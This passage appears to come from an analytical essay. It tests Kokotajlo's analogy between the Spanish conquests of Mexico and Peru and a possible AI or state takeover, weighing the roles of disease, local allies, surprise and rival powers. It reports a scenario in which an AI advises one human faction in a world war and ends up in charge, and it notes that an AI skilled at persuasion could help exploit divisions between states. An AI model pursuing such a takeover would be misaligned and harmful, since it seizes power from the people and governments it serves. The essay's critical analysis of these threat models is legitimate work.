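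In Africa, unlike in Mexico and Peru, disease worked against the Europeans. They held trading posts on the coast from the fifteenth century but conquered most of the interior only in the late nineteenth, when quinine gave them some protection from malaria and their weapons were far better than Cortés's. For most of that time, technology was evidently not enough without resistance to local diseases. The conquests of Mexico and Peru therefore cannot show what a small technological edge achieves when neither side has a large advantage from disease.

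Local allies seem at least as important. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors in the final attack on Tenochtitlán, which defeated the Aztecs. The city-state of Tlaxcala and other peoples who resented Aztec rule did most of the fighting. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and took control.

In the discussion under Grace's post, one reader cited the Spanish conquests as an example of a decisive strategic advantage. Others objected that the Spaniards relied on captured rulers, disease and thousands of rebels who wrongly expected to be better off afterwards. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have local help too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them on strategy and somehow ending up in charge after the war.

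Cortés's conquest of Mexico shows that a small actor can win without being stronger than everyone else combined. But he gained his decisive advantage there through politics, rather than arriving with one in technology, and he might have failed if Tlaxcala had chosen to keep fighting him.

Kokotajlo also has to show that these three men were not just lucky. He argues that so many successes from one corner of Europe in one period can't be a coincidence. He also says that the conquistadors had few failures, but they had more than he allows. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. The Mapuche in Chile resisted Spanish rule for centuries. Chinese fleets defeated Portuguese ships off China's southern coast in 1521 and 1522. The Chinese victories are especially relevant because China was a large, organised state with guns.

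### What carries over to a world of informed, armed states

Of the tactics used in earlier conquests, exploiting local divisions carries over best to the present. A state with a lead in AI or another technology would not have to fight every country at once, and could offer some of them protection or a share of the gains. Governments know how Spain's allies in Mexico fared, but some might still accept if they feared a neighbour more than the leading state. An AI that was good at persuasion and strategic advice could make such offers more effective without any new weapon.

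Surprise is harder to repeat on that scale. Pizarro captured Atahualpa thirteen years after Cortés had captured another emperor a few thousand kilometres away, and the trap worked because Atahualpa had apparently never heard of the earlier capture. A modern government would hear within hours that a rival had overthrown another state, and would examine how. The Incas also learned. Their later ruler Manco Inca destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but by then the Spaniards held the capital and he could not retake it. A method that worked everywhere on the same day would leave no time for this kind of learning, but the attacker would have to succeed without first practising on a smaller conquest.

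Seizing a ruler would also achieve less today, because states have deputies, rules of succession and, in some cases, plans for nuclear retaliation if their leaders die. The Aztecs and Incas had no way to strike back at Spain, whereas a state with a second-strike capability can retaliate against its attackers, so they cannot safely risk repeated failures.

There were also no rival great powers in Mexico or Peru to help the defenders. Kokotajlo wrote in his earlier argument about leads that, during the industrial era, any one of several great powers could have taken over most of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not resisted. They often did resist, and no single power took over all of that territory. American silver made Spain richer and helped pay for its wars in Europe, but Spain never dominated its opponents there, who had guns, ships and allies of their own.
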